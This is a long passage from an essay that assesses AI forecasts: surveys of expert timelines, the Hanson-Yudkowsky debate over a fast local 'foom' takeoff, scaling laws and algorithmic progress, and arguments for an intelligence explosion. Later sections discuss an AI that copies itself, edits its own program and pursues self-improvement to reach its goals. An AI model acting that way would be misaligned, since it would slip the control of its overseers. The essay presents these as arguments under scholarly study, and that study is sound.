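On Hanson's own list, none of the people he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but four of the six who commented on pace from 2014 onwards had. David Kelley, who worked on big data, saw it only in the previous two or three years, while Kautz and Legault saw it in the previous five. All three described a change that began between about 2011 and 2013.

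### Video, analogies, language and grasping

**Video description.** The 2012 program found objects in each frame, tracked them, chose a verb for the action and filled in the nouns and prepositions around it. Current models generate a description directly from the video. In May 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a set of 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos of up to an hour. Guessing would score 25%. This result can't be compared directly with the 2012 program's because they measure different things, but the newer task is plainly much harder than describing a short clip of somebody picking up a ball. Models still misjudge counts and directions in photographs, and there is no reason to expect fewer such errors with video. On simple clips, they probably perform nearly as well as people.

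Around 1990 Mitchell wrote Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the text analogies they tested, including puzzles of this type. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tried puzzles with a reshuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models got much worse, which suggested that they had relied on familiar sequences. Webb and colleagues replied that the models were failing to count letters, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles if it could write and run a short program.

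The models in that dispute are now old. AI has very probably reached human level on the puzzles that defined the field when Mitchell began. It is unclear whether it can draw a useful analogy between two distant subjects as well as a thoughtful person can. Either way, the field was 5% of the way to human level in 2012 and has since moved far faster than 5% every twenty years.

**Language.** The assumption of a constant rate failed most clearly here. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight reading and inference tasks that includes Winograd schemas, appeared in 2019. Models passed its human baseline of 89.8% in January 2021, a little over seven years after Cardie's answer. As with the Winograd schemas, a high score did not prove reliable understanding, but by late 2026 the best models also consistently answered most of the text-only questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly. Most researchers from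 1993 would agree that a program that can translate, summarise and answer questions about almost any text has done what their field set out to do.

**Robotic grasping.** Dollar's low figure has held up best. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley reported that their Dex-Net 4.0 system could empty bins of unfamiliar objects, with more than 95% of its attempts succeeding. That is a narrow version of the problem, since the robot only has to lift each object out. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, which it said could handle about 75% of the types of items it stores, at roughly the speed of its staff. A person can handle nearly all of them, and can also do very different tasks, such as buttoning a child's coat. Robots are still well short of human hands, but they have covered much more than another 1% of the distance. Dollar's remark that progress was speeding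 up was a better guide than his percentage.

The definition of human-level AI therefore matters a great deal. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" includes nurses, cooks and electricians, so a machine would have to do manual work to qualify. The cognitive tasks in the 2011 poll mostly don't require manual work.

### 372 years or 36

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers both kinds of question. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's arithmetic to 107 of the answers and to Hanson's own sample, counting from 2020. Hanson's sample gives a median of 372 years to human-level AI. The 2016 survey gives 36 years, the same as the median when researchers named a date directly.

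The figure of 372 years is calculated from an answer of 5% given in 2012. Progress of 5% in twenty years implies 400 years in total. Twenty of those had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020, which leaves 372.

Hanson's reply, in an email of February 2020, was that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. He suggested that AI Impacts apply the same limit. It did, and the results changed a great deal:

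| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Responses | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson was right that experience explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, since 142 is still much less than 372, though eight people are too few to say much.

AI Impacts suggests that veterans may give lower rates because most of the progress was recent, or that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. The first explanation can hold even if everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose that from 1996 to 2011 a field covered 5% of the distance, and from 2011 to 2016 it covered another 10%. A veteran who saw 15% in twenty years expects the remaining 85% to take about 113 years. Somebody who joined in 2011 saw 10% in five years and expects the rest to take about 43 years.

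Hanson sensibly preferred the veteran, whose long memory averages out the good and bad years, but averaging helps only if the good years are temporary. Deep learning was a lasting change in method, and the newcomers had spent a larger share of their careers using it, so their short memories were an advantage. Two-thirds of the respondents in 2016 said progress was accelerating.

Before the larger survey, *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) listed nine possible reasons why the two questions got conflicting answers. One is that asking for a date may invite the inside view, in which people underestimate how long a project will take. Hanson's sample was also small and may have happened to cover slow-moving fields. He asked people in conversation, and their answers matched his own opinion, so they may have agreed out of politeness. The questions may also be so hard that one or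 both sets of answers are meaningless.

Another item on her list fits later events best. Researchers might expect a few fast-growing fields to produce the full range of human skills, so that AI would not have to wait for slow progress in all of them. That is close to what happened, since language models came out of one field and then solved problems in analogy, question answering and describing pictures. For many purposes, a different method made knowledge representation unnecessary, without that field covering its remaining 90% one step at a time.

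Hanson repeated his estimate in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He wrote that half of AI's fields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need even longer. His forecast was conditional on past rates continuing, so almost no outcome could prove the literal claim false. It has been a poor guide to dates, because AI reached human level in language decades earlier than even the most optimistic figure he collected implied. Many of the percentages may still have been fair descriptions of 2012. A program whose sentences were true about a quarter of the time was a long way from human ability, but it was a mistake to infer from that distance how long the rest would take.

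### Whether experts know more than amateurs

Both methods assume that experts know something useful about the future of AI. Armstrong and Sotala doubted this in their 2012 study, partly because experts in any field tend to do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive, and most forecasters would wait decades to learn whether they were right.

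They then tested two popular suspicions against their collection of dated predictions. The first was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second suspicion, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that nobody had shown any expertise in predicting when AI would arrive.

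The comparison with amateurs turned out to be wrong. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column marked predictions that rested on expert judgement with no further argument, but Armstrong and Sotala read it as a list of experts. They could therefore count an expert who gave reasons as a non-expert, or an outsider who quoted experts as an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups, and Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal agents influenced Legg, was among the non-experts.

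Sotala wrote that he was "naturally embarrassed", but that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by occupation. Only 8% of those from AGI researchers were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% from other AI researchers and 50% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These differences don't show which group knew best. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, reaches a similar result with an edited version of the data. Its comparison suggests that enthusiasm could move a group's median date by a few decades at most.

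In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and their median expectation, according to AI Impacts, was that AI was fifty years away, in 2022. Experts have therefore not always predicted that AI is twenty years away. The 1972 group expected a longer wait than most groups did in 2012, and its forecast was better than the early field's reputation would suggest.

### How the dates have moved

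From 2016, AI Impacts used a stricter definition in its surveys: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was about 2056 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT was released after the 2022 survey closed, which probably explains much of the drop.

The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts more than a year of AI progress does. The same surveys asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet in 2023 the median for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the median of 2047 for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this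 gap as evidence of how strongly answers depend on how researchers frame the question. It is hard to treat 2047 as a careful estimate when other participants in the same survey, asked almost the same thing, gave a median of 2116.

The newest large survey comes from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since 2025. In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This matches the 50% year from the 2011 poll and from the most-cited researchers in 2013, but the target is now harder. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This definition drops physical work but requires AI to beat specialists instead of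 matching a typical worker.

The panel's date is also partly a forecast of other people's opinions, because members estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. In an earlier question of this kind, in 2025, the institute asked members what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. It first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities, and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

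Expert opinion on AI's importance has shifted more clearly. Between the panel's first round and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

One question from 2025 already has an answer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI helped to solve two of them in 2026. That favours the confident group by 2.7 to one, the ratio of the two probabilities. It came fourteen years before the deadline, which suggests that even the confident group may have expected a longer wait.

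Other short-term forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks related to AI research. Most of its forecasters expected human-level AI by 2040, earlier than respondents to the big surveys do.

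Some specialists have moved their dates much closer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI could replace a leading company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Replacing those programmers is a much narrower target than AGI, so his forecast doesn't contradict a panel that puts AGI at 2050. But his forecast rests on measured trends in what coding agents can do, whereas most survey respondents give a number without saying how they reached it.

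### When a 10% year goes by

Several of the old 10% years have passed. The combined group in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2022 as its 10% year, and no machine could carry out most human professions by then. Respondents who gave a 10% chance by 2022 expected this outcome, since they thought it 90% likely that it wouldn't happen by then, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction.

The absence of human-level AI by the end of 2022 is slight evidence against the respondents' forecasts. They gave that outcome a probability of 90%, while a sceptic who had ruled out human-level AI before 2023 gave it 100%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only ten to nine. Having 170 respondents doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because they were all forecasting the same event. A respondent who kept the rest of the forecast unchanged should have lowered the chance of human-level AI by 2040 from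 50% to 44%, since (50 − 10) / (100 − 10) is 0.44. Progress since 2022 is a good reason to raise it again.

A fairer test would use dates for many different events, because about half of the events should happen by their 50% years if the group is well calibrated. The 2016 survey included such dates. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists some of them: AI would be better than people at driving trucks by 2027, working in shops by 2031, writing bestselling books by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. The first of these dates is next year, and Grace herself regards the guesses as only weak evidence.

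## Hanson and Yudkowsky: a few insights, or hardware and accumulated knowledge

Robin Hanson's low estimates of progress fit his broader view that AI would come from many small advances by many people. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would be enough, and that a small team with the last insight might get far ahead of the rest of the world.

They argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published both exchanges and some later essays as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The event they disagreed about most has not happened, but several of their smaller predictions about how AI would develop are now easier to grade.

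### A basement or an economy

Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". He meant that one AI would get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, an event usually called a local takeoff. At Jane Street he described how it might start with "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team combines a few insights of its own with published research and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself.

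Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each roughly as important as Judea Pearl's work on how to reason about causes. He based this number on his reading in cognitive science and admitted that it was hard to defend precisely. His main evidence was a comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas as ours, and the five million years since our ancestors separated is too short for evolution to build much new machinery, yet chimpanzees do no science and take no part in the economy. He concluded that a fairly small change in a mind's basic design can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

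Hanson thought content mattered more, meaning the facts, habits and small skills a mind accumulates. He compared a mind to New York, whose streets and pipes are in many ways badly planned. A better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few people, because New York's value lies in everything already there.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in California demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computer tools to build better tools, and use those to build still better ones. If a small group could pull away from the world like this, Engelbart's should have. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

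Hanson also answered the chimpanzee comparison, arguing that humans surpassed chimpanzees by passing on what they learned. He thought a group of people with slightly better brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else. He pointed out that even twenty missing insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by only 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

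According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson gave a sudden local takeoff by a hand-coded AI a chance of less than 1%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. If it never happens, that will be only weak evidence for Hanson's view, because he gave that outcome about a 99% chance and Yudkowsky gave it about 90%. Their smaller predictions are therefore better evidence of whose picture of AI was more accurate.

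### Cyc and whole brain emulation

Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a database of hand-written common-sense facts, in 1984. He believed that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In his view, people would have to supply knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to learn by reading. Hanson found this plausible, praised the database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and expected serious AI projects to import it.

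Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "bogus" and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nothing would connect its symbols to real people or places. Hanson replied that random words would ruin a person's ability to converse too, so the test was a poor measure of knowledge.

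Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The company behind it still has customers, but developers of the leading language models did not need its database. Hanson had become less confident by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

But Hanson's objection to the test was good. A language model receives an arbitrary number in place of each word and learns from an enormous amount of text how the numbers relate to one another. Random names are therefore no obstacle to a system that can learn enough of these relations. Cyc's weakness was that people had to enter the relations by hand.

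Hanson thought whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain, was somewhat more likely to come first than hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. AI is now far ahead, while the largest brain anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. This favors Yudkowsky only slightly, because both men were very unsure of the dates.

### Whether AI systems would share what they learn

A local takeoff is more likely if AI projects can't use each other's work. In 2011 Yudkowsky compared the projects of the time to species, whose members share genes only with each other. He thought this separation would last. He wrote that if two AIs each saw an apple and formed their own ideas about it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", even if they ran the same program.

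Hanson expected the variety to disappear. New technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, then converge on one that works, and after that people can share parts and improvements. He gave steam-powered cars as an example of a form that lost.

AI did converge, mostly on neural networks and then on the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post that graded the debate, calls Hanson "the clear winner" on sharing. Researchers routinely build on networks that were trained for other purposes. For Flamingo, for example, DeepMind joined a trained vision network to a trained language model. Researchers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their parameters.

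Several readers of the review disagreed, because averaging generally works only when both networks started as copies of the same trained network. If two teams train separately, the fifth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other, so averaging them produces nonsense. Readers also pointed out that companies often train a new model from scratch and discard the old one. Yudkowsky's point about the apple was therefore largely correct for raw parameters.

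An easier way to share is to train one model on the output of another, which developers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% as much computing power to train. Distillation works even if two language models store information differently, because the second needs only the first one's answers and both can use English. Hanson was right that systems would share, though he expected them to do it through common standards.

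Improvements to the design of AI systems have spread even more easily. Within a few years of the transformer's publication, Google's competitors were using it for text, images and speech. Yudkowsky had written that self-improvements "will definitely stay put, not spread", but only if projects continued to have incompatible designs. Designs instead became more compatible, as Hanson had predicted. Laboratories have since become more secretive. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and training method, but other companies still produced comparable models.

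### Scaling laws and a billionfold increase

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about computing power. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He argued that evolution was a poor designer and that brain cells, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, are so slow that the brain must waste much of its capacity. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI mostly succeeds when cheaper hardware lets researchers "implement old methods more vigorously".

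Neither of them had what later researchers found, which was a formula for how much a language model gains from more computing power. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to their experiments:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *L*, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with unlimited size and data would still have a loss of 1.69, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

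For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the second term is 0.16 and the third is 0.28, so the loss is 2.13. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the terms fall to 0.07 and 0.15, and the loss falls to 1.91. This hundredfold increase in training compute, from 1.2 × 10²² operations to 1.2 × 10²⁴, halves the avoidable part of the loss from 0.44 to 0.22.

With a hundred times the computing power, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15% instead of 12%, when the best possible figure is about 18%. This small gain can matter because the smaller model already predicts the easy words well, so many of the remaining gains are on hard ones, such as the number at the end of a calculation. Halving the avoidable loss again takes about another hundredfold increase in computing power.

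Developers paid for these increases. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. That is thirty doublings, ten more than in Hanson's example. Jaguar, the fastest supercomputer of late 2009, would have needed about 9,000 years to do the Grok 4 run.

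Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in total. It concludes that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale". Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, because companies have also bought many more chips and run them for longer. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year.

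Anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's view would have found this very surprising. His claim about desktops is harder to refute, because it was about the best possible design. A language model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, which a good desktop of 2008 could do in a second or so if the model fitted in its memory. But such a model is much weaker than the best ones, and it first has to be trained, which nobody has found a way to do on a desktop.

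### How much came from better algorithms

Training compute explains only part of the progress, because developers have also learned to get more out of each operation. A new method that reaches the same result with a third of the training compute has the same effect as tripling the compute. Researchers multiply the growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute."

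Researchers disagree widely about the size of the efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar rate, about threefold a year, from the falling cost of running models. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

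Other methods give very different results. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, kept the data and model size fixed so that only the algorithms could make a difference. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracked the least training compute any model had yet used to reach each level of ability, and measured how quickly it fell.

The last column of the table shows the share of growth in effective compute that each estimated gain would account for if training compute grows fivefold a year. Because the two gains multiply, the share for a gain of *g* is log *g* / (log *g* + log 5).

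| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 23% |
| Epoch AI, 231 language models | 2.8× | 39% |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 46% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 59% |
| MIRI, catching up to a given ability | 60× | 72% |

These figures support anything from a minor role for algorithms to a dominant one. MIRI's figure is the least reliable. Epoch AI warns that similar methods, which fit lines through a handful of models, have sometimes given absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess has an 80% range of 2 to 50.

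Epoch AI also doubts that these figures measure algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are fairly similar in design. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the visible changes to the algorithm seem far too small to account for that. Better data probably explains much of the gain, and in Hanson's terms much of that is content. Developers now filter their text carefully, pay specialists to write more, and use earlier models to generate examples.

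Scale explains some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network for handling sequences. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the changes they studied would together improve efficiency more than 20,000-fold, though they ran no experiment above 10¹⁸. A small project that discovered the transformer would therefore have gained much less from it than a large company could.

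The same experiment also partly supports Yudkowsky. Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from only two changes, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its data. That looks more like a few insights than thousands of small ones. In its list of work on *AI software progress*, Epoch AI also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

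The better balance between model size and training data came from the scaling law. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used similar compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. The idea is simple, but they trained more than 400 models to find it, so even this insight depended on a lot of hardware.

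One reader of the LessWrong review argued for the importance of algorithms by suggesting that people in 2008 could have gone a long way with the hardware they had if someone had sent them the design of the transformer. This is right up to a point. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, which the Jaguar supercomputer could have done in about two weeks in 2009, ten years before GPT-2 came out. So not knowing what to build held back the first useful language models, but people who had the design would still have lacked the computing power to train the models of 2026.

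### Five laboratories

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had far more computing power than other AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

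Training a leading model now costs too much for a team in a basement. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was seeking money to build a self-improving AI itself, and no project of that size has come close to the state of the art.

Hanson's picture doesn't fit perfectly either. He asked readers to imagine "a large community of AI developers" who traded parts and improvements, but only five companies are at the front. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power is still outside the top laboratories, but that their share could grow a lot within a few years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A major site of the Chinese company Huawei has 7% of that.

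Still, none of the five has pulled far ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of benchmarks with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI led by roughly seven weeks of progress. This comparison covers only released models, so a laboratory could be further ahead in private.

In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", but couldn't rule out that a large organisation would build it with enormous computing power. A local takeoff from one of the five laboratories would bear out his main fear, but not his expectation about who would cause it.

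### The 2023 review

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most careful attempt to score the two men. The reviewer graded one book of about 700 pages to avoid picking only flattering or embarrassing quotations. The review covers only predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and mostly ones that the book repeats. For each, the reviewer asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

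| Prediction | Better forecast, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Whether Cyc was promising | Yudkowsky |
| Whether AI or emulation would come first | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Whether AI systems could share what they learn | Hanson |
| Whether improvements would spread between projects | Hanson |
| Whether algorithms mattered much more than computing power | Hanson |

The review concludes that Hanson probably did "a little better", but that a reader who weighs the topics differently could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The three-to-two score is fragile because the two predictions about sharing depend on the same fact, that AI converged on one kind of design. Counting them as one would tie the score at two each.

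The reviewer did not score a further question, how much human knowledge an AI needs. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than anyone without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this in his favor because centuries of Go knowledge had proved unnecessary. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without much accumulated knowledge.

The review contrasts AlphaGo Zero with programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, which it says needed human examples to get started. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself. Language models are much better evidence for Hanson because they depend on an enormous amount of human writing. The review notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture.

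### General models against specialised parts

Yudkowsky thinks he won the debate. In a later discussion that the review quotes, he wrote that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between his views and Hanson's. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many separate skills and did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky remembered replying that people can design cars even though the brain has no region for it.

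The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find that argument, but Yudkowsky made a similar one in 2008. He wrote that an AI with a person's ability at a job such as biology research could also learn many other jobs, much as an economy that can make toasters can make other things. He therefore doubted that the world would fill up with AIs that each had one human skill. The most capable systems of 2026 are general models, so this prediction has done well, and the review gives it too little weight. Yudkowsky was less fair to Hanson. The forecast of many specialist AIs attributed to Hanson was Yudkowsky's own summary, which he admitted at the time might misrepresent Hanson's view.

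Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers then fed text into a transformer and got systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems. These systems may not be human-level in every respect, but they are much closer than his claim suggested they could be.

In the comments under the same post, though, Hanson said that an AI project would still have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on most of what people have written does that. Hanson was right that AI would need this inheritance, but wrong to hope it would come through databases like Cyc. Yudkowsky was closer on the method. Earlier in the exchange, he had described an AI that starts with much less built in than a human baby and works out some of the rest as it runs.

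Another reader of the review thought both men were too vague to score, and compared them to astrologers, whose skill is writing things that later seem to have come true. That is a fair complaint about their central claim, because neither man defined an insight, but their claims about Cyc, emulation and desktop computers were quite specific. The transformer could be one of Yudkowsky's ten insights. But an earlier translation system already used attention, the transformer's main component, so it could also be a rearrangement of older designs, as Hanson said new designs almost always are.

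### What the two arguments were worth

Hanson's general reasoning was sounder than Yudkowsky's. He took patterns that economists had seen in many industries, such as convergence on one design and the spread of improvements, and applied them to AI, where they held. They also gave him reasonable grounds to doubt that a few people could get far ahead of everyone else. He made his mistakes when judging particular AI methods, where economics was little help.

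Yudkowsky's reasoning about hardware was weak. He argued that a desktop is enough because evolution is a poor designer, but that requires somebody to find a vastly better design, and he had no evidence that anyone was about to. His comparison between chimpanzees and humans was also weak evidence because the size of the human brain may explain part of the difference, a problem it shares with Deutsch's argument from DNA.

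He was also wrong about which method would work. Neural networks succeeded, but he recalled answering "emphatically not" when asked whether he was using them, because he thought a builder should understand how an AI works. His reasoning has held up as a warning about safety, since developers still can't explain most of what their models do.

Yudkowsky's forecast of a local takeoff is still open, but he has revised his account of how it would happen. In 2021 he wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needs and how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. Abilities had "started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement", and he could now imagine AI reaching or passing the human level that way. In 2008 he had thought such steady progress, driven by programmers, was possible but unlikely. He had also said in advance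 that it would count against him "to some degree".

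## The argument that AI would rapidly improve itself

Yudkowsky's forecast of a local takeoff relies on a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Because designing machines is intellectual work, Good argued, a machine that did all intellectual work better than people would also design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the resulting very fast rise in ability an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

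Between 2010 and 2012, several writers tried to state this argument more precisely. It contains three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will help build better AI, that this feedback will be fast, and that it will start only when AI reaches human level. As of December 2026, there is a good deal of evidence on the first and third claims, but much less on speed.

### Chalmers's premises

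The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

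Chalmers added that each step could fail if something intervened, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He thought a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely obstacle. He also set loose time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. An explosion that took forty years would fit his argument, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind weeks or hours.

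To support the second premise, Chalmers asked whether people could easily improve on the method that first produced human-level AI. Some methods don't allow this. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to make their next child a genius, and a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

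The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI could build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

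Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He argued that Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing important, although their brains differ only slightly. This is weak evidence, because Turing drew on decades of other people's mathematics, and equally clever people in earlier centuries designed no computers.

### Copies and spare hardware

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave reasons to expect the feedback to be fast. They argued that an AI could move to faster computers, edit its own program and copy itself, so one good AI researcher could become thousands as soon as somebody had the hardware to run them. They also argued that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to improve itself, because a more capable AI is more likely to achieve its goal.

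The number of possible copies depends on how much hardware is available when the AI arrives. Carl Shulman, who had criticised Legg's narrow range of dates, examined this with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper started from a common argument that computers as powerful as the brain would soon be cheap, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

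Sandberg doubted that more computing power would bring equally large gains in AI software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk, Sandberg wrote that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Sandberg suggested that progress might depend on rare insights that came no faster when more people looked for them.

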